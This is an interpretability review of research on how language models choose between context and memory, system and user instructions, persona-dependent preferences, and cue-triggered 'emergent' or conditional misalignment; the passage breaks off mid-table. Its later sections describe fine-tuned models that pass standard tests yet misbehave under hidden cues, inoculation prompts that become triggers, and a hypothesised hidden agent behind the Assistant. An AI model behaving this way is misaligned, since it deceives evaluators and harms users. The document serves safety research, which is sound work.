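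The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the instruction. Minder and colleagues scored models by pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers "London" when told to follow the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it. A model that always answers from memory gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

The researchers fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. After training, pair accuracy was 85–95%, but it was lower on arithmetic problems in which the prompt redefines a number. For example, "5 = 9" changes the answer to (5 + 1)/2 from 3 to 5.

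### Separating the choice from the answers

Minder and colleagues assumed that a model needs at least three steps, in some order: recall an answer, read an answer from the prompt, and choose between them. They built a set of patching experiments for each step.

| Step | Run that supplies the activity | Run that receives it | Effect of a successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | "Ignore", capital of France | "Listen", otherwise identical | "London" becomes "Paris" |
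| Recall | "Ignore", capital of France | "Ignore", capital of Italy | "Rome" becomes "Paris" |
| Read | "Listen", prompt gives London | "Listen", prompt gives Rome | "Rome" becomes "London" |

They also ran the first experiment in reverse. In each case they patched only the outputs of attention layers at the last token, since attention has to bring the relevant information there. Llama's 32 layers allow more than four billion combinations, so the researchers used a search that needs far fewer runs:

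1. Patch the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the supplied answer becomes likely at some depth in the model.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the answer stays likely.
3. If later layers suppress the answer before the output, patch those layers too, one at a time, until the model gives it.

To see which answer was likely partway through, they used a method that has the model itself translate an intermediate activation into words.

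In Llama, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the choice in both directions. These layers seem to carry the instruction rather than the answer, because "London" stayed unlikely until after layer 24. Later layers seem to use the instruction to fetch an answer. The recalled and copied answers arrived through different sets of layers, and both depended on layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other according to the instruction, which would make it part of the gate.

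### Swapping one coordinate

The researchers then looked for a single direction that carries the instruction in the residual stream after layer 16. If u is a vector of length 1 and h is the stream's state at the last token, the swap is

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h_target + uuᵀh_source

The first term is the target state without its component along u, and the second is the source state's component along u. For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), h_target = (2, 1) and h_source = (−5, 0). The target's coordinate along u is 2 and the source's is −3, so the swap moves the target by −5 along u, to (−1, −3). The target's coordinate perpendicular to u stays the same.

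Minder and colleagues found u by freezing the model's weights and adjusting u to make the source's answer as likely as possible after the swap. This procedure builds on distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their method rotates a network's activity, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent finds the rotation whose swaps best match the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts.

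They illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. Inputs (0, 1) give activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28. The output is true if the activations sum to more than 1.8. Copying the first neuron's activation from the second run into the first gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false, as if the network did not represent its first input separately. If the rotation is undone before the swap, the swap changes only the first input, and the output becomes true.

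A successful swap can still mislead researchers about what a subspace represents. In a language model that judged whether one word entails another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that appeared to represent entailment but actually contained the identities of the two words. Minder and colleagues' next experiment makes it unlikely that the direction in Llama similarly carries answers instead of the choice between them. They removed the instruction and set the coordinate along u to +6 for "listen" or −6 for "ignore", regardless of the question. The same two values cannot encode "London" and "Paris" for one question and different answers for the next.

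With these settings, the fine-tuned Llama reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The direction also worked in versions of Llama that had not learned the task. The ordinary instruction-following version reached 73% without examples, far above its accuracy with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction was less effective in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Mistral and Gemma each had their own direction, which transferred similarly.

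The transfer suggests that fine-tuning taught the models to use a switch they already had. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) supports this by comparing attention heads in base and instruction-tuned models. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads for resolving conflicts were the same in both. Ablating the top five heads that favour the prompt lowered a measure of reliance on the prompt by 0.83 in the base version of Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama, while ablating random late heads had almost no effect.

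Versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more widely along u also performed the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlations for Mistral and Gemma were above 0.87. These correlations are weaker evidence than the steering results, because a model that understands the instruction better may represent it more distinctly in many places.

### What happens to the unused answer

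Fixing the component along u at different values can produce either answer, so both must still be retrievable after layer 16, at least when the prompt does not say which to use. Patching the "listen" signal into an "ignore" run also produced "London", so the instruction to ignore the prompt had not erased that answer. This fits late selection better than early suppression. However, the unused answer may stay at earlier tokens until attention copies it to the last token, where the choice takes effect, much as an output gate retrieves an item from working memory.

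Other experiments show suppression. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that process both text and images a false statement about a person, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted towards the remembered answer. Restoring the original outputs of the feed-forward layers at those tokens largely cancelled the shift. The false statement had therefore caused early suppression by weakening recall in those layers.

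With pictures, the model identifies the subject too late for this suppression to work well. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap. Paraselli and colleagues did not tell the models which source to use, so their result does not contradict the finding by Minder and colleagues. Suppression may weaken recall by default but leave enough of the remembered information for a later switch to use.

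A model can also switch away from the correct answer late in its computation. *CoRect* (2026) reports that in 282 of 500 cases, the correct answer was the model's leading candidate at some layer but not in its final output. In 128 of these, it led until the last layer.

In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) argue that misleading text bypasses the correct answer without erasing it. In three models, the text shifted the residual stream nearly at right angles to the correct answer's output direction, with average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, so this is weak evidence that the answer survives. Support for the correct answer also collapsed in the last fifth of the layers.

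A probe for the unused answer can also succeed by identifying the chosen option and eliminating it, as *Before the Choice* (2026) demonstrates in a task with two options. If every prompt that offers "London" also has "Paris" as the remembered answer, a probe could output "Paris" without detecting any trace of it. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) uses a stricter test. It changes the selected item, then checks whether two continuations from the same altered state can produce both answers. In a Qwen base model that answered questions about capitals, the two continuations could produce both.

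### How well the switch generalises

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared Minder and colleagues' method with a simpler one on a benchmark of conflicting facts. The simpler method's vector is the average activity on questions alone minus the average on the same questions with a false statement added. They add the vector to favour memory and subtract it to favour the prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the researchers were steering towards.

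| Model | Memory: unsteered | Memory: Minder | Memory: Lou | Prompt: unsteered | Prompt: Minder | Prompt: Lou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

Minder and colleagues' method moved every model in the intended direction, but often by only a few points. Some of the remaining errors may come from questions where one of the answers was never available.

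A vector from one benchmark also worked on others, though unevenly. In Llama, it raised the share of answers from memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on one benchmark and from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. When the prompt contained retrieved documents that contradicted what the model had learned, the vector raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 82%.

Lou and colleagues interpret the vector as a preference between sources, but vectors they computed with irrelevant text instead of false statements had much of the same effect. On the benchmark with the largest gain, these vectors raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original vector. Steering towards memory also reduced Llama's accuracy on questions with no conflicting text, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the benchmark.

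Switching individual attention heads is less reliable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identifies the heads that most strongly favour the prompt when it contains a short false statement, and finds that half of them have the opposite effect when the prompt contains a longer, coherent passage. A head's role depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a direction that several heads read or write may be a better target than any single head.

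### Conflicts between instructions

A similar switch might decide which of two instructions a model obeys. Developers usually put their instructions in a system message, which is supposed to take priority over what the user writes. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that probes could predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow. But the direction for system-user conflicts differed from the directions for conflicts between, for example, a chief executive and an intern.

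Zeng then tried to strengthen the system message's influence with a vector derived from prompts in which one instruction had majority support. One test instruction asked for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. The vector shortened the answers whichever instruction was in the system message. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but a vector that only shortened answers would have produced the same result.

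Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They studied conflicts between instructions, such as a system message that asks for JSON and a user who asks for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on the model's activations at the last token before the reply predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it.

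At that point, a probe may detect how the reply will start, such as with the bracket that opens a JSON object. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) documents this problem in models that reason before answering. A probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before.

The steering results are better evidence. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts and averaged their directions. Adding the average at layer 12 raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent replies, but this failed in two of the eight arrangements they tested. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6%. The team chose all these directions for how well they predict the outcome, whereas Minder and colleagues chose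 u for its effect on the answer. Training a direction for its effect might therefore find a better switch between instructions.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) instead selects the attention heads that contribute most directly to the output. Steering all the other heads sometimes produced worse results than no steering, which suggests that the selected heads play a large part in resolving the conflict.

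Models may also have no single switch that represents authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 models on conflicting instructions. Models followed the first instruction in 72% to 95% of cases when both were in one message, but in only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A direction that seems to represent the system's authority could partly represent the position of its instruction, so researchers need to vary position and role separately.

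### A source is not an aim

Minder and colleagues' direction is a strong example of a control signal that researchers can change separately from the content it selects. But the model has the same aim at either setting, to answer the question. The setting changes whether it draws on the context or on its memory.

As with most task vectors, researchers have tested the direction mainly on short answers, so it is unclear whether the model's choice between context and memory would persist through a long task. Lou and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied their vector to tasks where a model must follow rules about length, structure or content throughout its reply. Llama's scores on two such benchmarks rose only from 33.6% to 35.0% and from 14.5% to 14.9%. The equivalent in the maze network would be a single number that controls whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the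 corner in any maze, and Mini and colleagues found nothing like it.

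## Whether different personas share one representation of preference

A persona is the character whose outlook and manner a language model adopts. Changing the persona can change what the model is trying to do, unlike switching between context and memory. Google's Gemma 3 27B normally plays a helpful Assistant, but when prompted to be Damien Kross, a sadist who finds constructive tasks disgusting, it chooses different work. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether each persona has its own representation of preference or several personas share one.

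In the formula a = π(s, g(c)), the persona is part of the context c, and its preferences are part of g(c). A probe trained only on the Assistant might also detect what another persona favours if the two share a representation of preference, but could miss it if they don't.

### From choices to a scale of preference

Gilg and colleagues adapted a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. A model's answer can depend on which outcome comes first, so they asked in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

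They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, the utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or about 84%, of comparisons. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match all the choices.

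No scale of value can fit a model that consistently prefers a parrot to a painting, a painting to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that these cycles became rarer as models grew, occurring less than 1% of the time in the largest. They conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The fit shows only that a model chooses as if it had a scale of value, which is closer to a behavioural objective than to an internal one.

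To look for an internal representation of preference, Gilg and colleagues replaced the outcomes with tasks and made the model carry out whichever task it chose. Their pool of 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task, they showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activity at the token that ends the user's message. They then trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from this activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.874 in Gemma, at the layer they later used for steering, and at 0.946 in the best layer of a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B.

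A probe could perform this well without detecting any preference. If Gemma prefers fiction, the probe could predict a high utility just by recognising a request for a story. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better, especially on topics missing from the training data.

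The size of this advantage depends on the encoder. In Gilg's earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the correlation on new topics was 0.82 for Gemma and 0.35 for a small encoder. A commenter called the comparison unfair, and a stronger encoder came close to the 0.63 that Gilg found with the base version of Gemma. A description of the task therefore predicts a good deal of the preference.

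More convincing evidence comes from changing the preference while keeping the task the same. The researchers told the model it loved or hated a subject such as cheese, then offered it tasks such as a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was fascinated by a topic in one version and bored by it in the other. Out of 50 tasks, the task matching that topic had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

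### When the persona reverses the score

Gilg and colleagues also compared scores for harmful requests and their harmless rewrites under different personas. They applied the probe trained on the Assistant to Gemma's activity at the end of a reply they had written for it. Under the Assistant persona, harmful requests scored far below harmless ones (standardised difference −4.52). Under the evil persona, harmful requests scored higher (+1.15). The text encoder did not show this reversal.

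The reversal was this clear only in Gemma at that position. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it. In a similar test with true and false statements, the result reversed in Gemma at both positions when the persona was a liar.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of reversal along directions that seemed to represent facts and ethics. They told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Their probe then scored false answers as true and true answers as false. They suggest that the probe may have been detecting which answer the model represented as appropriate, which is usually the true one.

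They therefore trained another probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify true answers in both. Its scores still reversed during a conversation about whether the model is conscious, but only for related questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a script where two models argued about their consciousness, the scores swung back and forth. A direction's relation to the truth can therefore change while its relation to the current role stays the same.

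### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference direction affects behaviour, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks together. They added the direction to the activity at task A's tokens and subtracted it at task B's, with a strength c measured as a fraction of the activity's typical size at that layer. As c went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability that Gemma chose task A rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, so the exact figures may slightly overstate what is still a very large effect. Steering only one task had about half the effect.

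In the earlier report, steering changed the probability by only about 17 percentage points, using a direction from layer 31. In the later experiment, steering worked best at layer 23 and had almost no effect after layer 35. The best layer for steering therefore comes before the layers where the probe reads preferences best, which are 26 to 35.

Patching suggests this happens because Gemma evaluates each task at that task's own tokens, then stores its choice at the end of the message, where later layers read it. The researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activity from the token that ends the user's message into the original run. Copying it at any single layer from 28 to 34 changed the choice more than half the time.

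The stored choice partly specifies a position. In a follow-up on 200 prompts, patching all layers at this token changed the choice 84% of the time. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the patch still worked 31% of the time, apparently by making Gemma choose whatever was in the same position. The rest of the effect required the preferred task to be present.

Gemma can choose without the preference direction, though. When the researchers removed it from the activity at every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions, or that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. Removing a random direction is an equally small change but disrupted Gemma's choices more, which counts against the second explanation.

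Steering also failed in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering changed the probability of choosing the steered task by at most 0.06 across the six layers tested, and steering up to 40 times more strongly did not help much. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering a single direction is less effective in such models.

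### One axis with different contents

Suppose a model's activity has three coordinates, and a probe trained on the Assistant reads only the first. Under the Assistant, a birthday poem has activity (2, 1, 0) and a threatening letter has (−2, 1, 0). Under an evil persona, the poem has activity (−1, −1, 0) and the letter has (1, −1, 0). The probe ranks the two tasks correctly for both personas. The first coordinate means something like "favoured now", and the persona determines where each task falls on it. The second coordinate marks which persona is active. If the third coordinate instead encoded the evil persona's preferences, the Assistant's probe could not read them.

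Gilg and colleagues tested whether personas share one representation of preference, using the Assistant and six personas that they created by prompting Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil Damien Kross. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences would score −0.146. The Assistant's probe scored +0.243 when applied to Gemma's activity under the evil persona. It therefore captured some of what the evil persona favoured, but only about 6% of the variation in that persona's utilities.

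The results across personas are stronger evidence than this one figure. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. When the researchers applied the Assistant's direction to both tasks, it also steered every persona's choices almost completely.

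Yet each probe's predictions also reflected the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Across the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant, the predictions correlated on average at 0.674 with the utilities of the training persona, but only at 0.43 with those of the persona the probe was supposed to predict. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71. This is what one would expect if a probe learns both a shared signal and features of the tasks its own persona likes, and varied training data helps separate the two.

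The result for the evil persona also depends on experimental details. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of −0.16 between the Assistant's probe and the same character's utilities, although a probe trained on a different villain reached 0.68. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract, but by the October 2026 revision it said only that some preference information transfers.

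Results for fine-tuned personas are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, probe transfer between the sadist and the Assistant was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05), even though a probe trained on either persona worked on that persona. Personas from narrow fine-tuning may differ from prompted ones in other ways, since *when role playing do models believe what they say* reports that the fine-tuned personas defend false claims more often than aligned models do.

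*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that sharing is also limited among prompted personas. The direction it extracts for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona, which affects both probes and steering. The evidence fits a partly shared axis better than a universal axis or a separate axis for each persona.

### Preference or compliance?

A persona prompt is also an instruction, so the axis might represent how well a task complies with the prompt. Harmful tasks would then score highly under the evil persona because they comply with its prompt.

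Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the evil persona choose a helpful task, against its prompt. If the direction increased compliance, they argue, it should push the persona towards the harmful task whichever task they steered. This rules out a general increase in compliance, but the direction could still be a label that marks a task as fitting the prompt, because adding that label to a helpful task would also make the persona choose it.

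Their other arguments deal with that version better. They trained the Assistant's probe without a persona prompt, and the Llama characters had no persona prompt either because their personas were in the weights. The researchers also tested prompts with conflicting preferences, such as "You love math; you find cheese tedious" before a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how much each preference counts, but the probe tracked how the model weighed them in its choices. Moving the evil persona's prompt to an earlier message also made little difference to steering. The probability of choosing the steered task ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

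A commenter on the earlier report proposed that the direction might mark whatever the text is likely to focus on next. Gilg answered that the probe scores each task alone. That is a good answer for the probe, but steering happens when two tasks are present, and making one more prominent might be enough to get it chosen. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or prominence.

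### The Assistant as a default character

If the persona determines where things fall on the preference axis, something in the network has to represent the persona. Researchers often look for this representation with persona vectors, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts for 53 traits. These are steering vectors computed in the usual way, from contrasting examples. The vector for "evil", for instance, might come from cruel and kind answers to the same questions.

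When Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction while the evil persona answered questions about itself, a judge's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore seems to strengthen whatever the current persona favours, whereas a vector for "evil" should make every persona more evil.

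Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped personas more broadly. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's activity for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant was within 3% of the range from the end of this direction, but nearer the middle on the other main directions.

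The steering direction was the default Assistant's activity minus the average activity across all the roles. Pushing a model away from the Assistant made it more willing to take on another identity, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Some conversations caused the same shift without steering, especially when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own workings. Limiting how far the activity could move along this direction reduced the harmful and bizarre replies that followed this shift.

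The main directions in persona space were nearly identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. Lu and colleagues conclude that models probably learn this space from pretraining text, and that later training places the Assistant in one region of it.

A model's position on the Assistant Axis is a reasonable candidate for a context signal, and the preference axis may carry some of the content that this signal selects. Testing this would require pushing a model along the Assistant Axis without changing the prompt, then checking whether its tasks change order on the preference axis.

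It is less clear where in the network a persona takes effect. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds large differences between personas only in the last third of the layers. But *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Poonia and Jain, finds that early feed-forward layers add information to the tokens that describe the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses. Both findings can hold if a persona begins to shape the computation well before its effects are widespread. Steering preferences in Gemma also worked best in layers before the last third.

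### Is there one agent behind the personas?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour, and describe several possibilities.

On the "shoggoth" view, the model is an agent with its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. On the "router" view, which falls between these, a simple gate chooses among personas and can pursue a goal that none of them has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even if no character cares about engagement.

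Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which preferences appeared outside the Assistant's replies. They wrote a user message that promised a coin flip between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and stopped just before the result. The model had to continue the message rather than reply to it. In one case, it assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the task it likes and 1% to the other. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the task it likes, while its base model usually put the probability near 50%.

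An agent behind the mask could produce this result by steering the story towards what it wants. The Assistant's traits could also carry over into other text the model writes, as in the operating system view. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles which explanation is right.

Gilg and colleagues tested one version of the single-agent view, in which every persona has the Assistant's preferences underneath and the probe detects those. If so, a probe's errors should be biased towards the Assistant's preferences, whichever personas it was trained and tested on. After they accounted for the training and test personas, the remaining predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and resembled the aura and strategist personas' preferences about as much as the Assistant's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant, but the test provides little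 evidence for or against a hidden agent with unfamiliar goals, because nobody knows which preferences to look for.

A preference axis shared across personas would not settle whether the model has wants of its own. An actor who plays many parts could use one representation to keep track of what each character wants, but so could a simulator that has no wants.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), two members of Gilg's team, discuss what should count as one agent. They consider three main candidates for the mind, if there is one: the model as it runs in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona across all the model's conversations. In favour of the first, they point out that attention carries far more information from one token to the next than the written transcript does. If Gemma begins a conversation as the Assistant and ends it as Damien Kross,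 the first option implies that one mind's preferences have reversed, while the other two imply that a different mind has taken over.

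## Misaligned behaviour that training ties to a cue

Fine-tuning can give a model a malicious side that appears without a prompt asking for it, whereas Damien Kross appears only when a prompt describes him. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from one kind of bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They think that models learn malicious characters from pretraining text, and that training on bad answers amplifies these characters because they would give such answers.

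Developers can dilute bad training data with good data, or train on good data afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the resulting models can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Fish dishes made up 20% of the data and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to involve the sea or fishing. For the three reworded questions they report in detail, the rates of misaligned answers were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. These rates are based on few misaligned answers, but the questions were not about recipes, so the model had learned more than to put poison in fish dishes.

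In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that asked for every answer in a code-like format.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
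| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared under the coding-style prompt even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated a misaligned GPT-4o's bad answers, but they tested the model without a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. Misalignment fell to nearly zero on standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding-style prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

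### A gate or a stronger tendency?

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to features of the training data. A logistic formula can express this:

P(misaligned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + wc)))

where b is the general tendency, c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and w is the effect of the cue. When GPT-4o learned from insecure code alone, a coding context raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, which corresponds to b = −1.4 and w = 2. For the mixture with 90% insecure code, rates of 0.4% and 25% correspond to b = −5.5 and w = 4.4.

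If the ordinary conversations had only lowered b, the cue would have raised misalignment to about 3%. The tests were not identical, so these values are rough, but they suggest that adding the conversations also made the model's behaviour depend more on the cue. This makes sense, because a model fits mixed data better if it distinguishes code from conversation.

All of this evidence is behavioural, and the researchers did not look for a gate inside the models. The formula does not require a gate that selects a separate goal, because it has a single tendency that the cue strengthens. The rates of misaligned answers are not enough to tell whether the cue selects a separate goal in the network or strengthens a single tendency.

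### When the remedy becomes the cue

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during fine-tuning that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. Developers hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. But because the instruction accompanies every bad example, it can itself become a cue for the bad behaviour.

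Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that told it to be malicious. The model passed the standard tests without a system prompt, but became misaligned under the training prompt and under harmless prompts that asked it to be truthful or direct. The harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

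They found a stronger effect with a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's identity when a request uses a particular format. Without inoculation, models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31% of the time in that format. After inoculation with an instruction about role-play, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was nearly 100% across the nine models in which inoculation had worked. An instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some models. With a different inoculation prompt, however, only very similar prompts brought it back.

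The context signal in these models therefore seems to depend partly on wording rather than meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a special token intended to confine unsafe behaviour. The behaviour often still appears when the instruction containing the token is negated, or when an English synonym replaces the token. Researchers looking for the signal should vary the wording and meaning of prompts separately.

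The training method also affects how often the model is misaligned. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt produced misalignment 21.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data.

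*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and trains the model to respond the same way with the prompt as it would without it.

### Finding the misaligned content

Researchers have had more success finding the mechanism that produces misaligned answers than finding what activates it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning the model on bad data. They steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had become more active, then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

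The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature represents a particular kind of character, unlike the preference axis that personas partly share. These results are causal evidence about what the feature represents, but the experiment did not test what activates it in one context and not another.

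The feature might still help reveal misalignment that depends on a cue. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment at the same percentage. However, the two teams diluted their data differently, and neither measured the feature and tested for conditional misalignment in the same model. A natural next experiment would be to measure the feature in a conditionally misaligned model, with and without its cue.

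Similar features exist in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with publicly available weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The pretraining documents most closely connected to these features included stories about villains and domination.

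In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads that contribute to a misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, each on a different kind of harmful advice. For each copy, they computed the direction from misaligned and aligned answers, then patched single heads from the copy into the original model and measured how far each head moved the original model's activations towards that direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

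They tested the top five heads in each copy by replacing their outputs with those of the original model.

| Harmful advice in training | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
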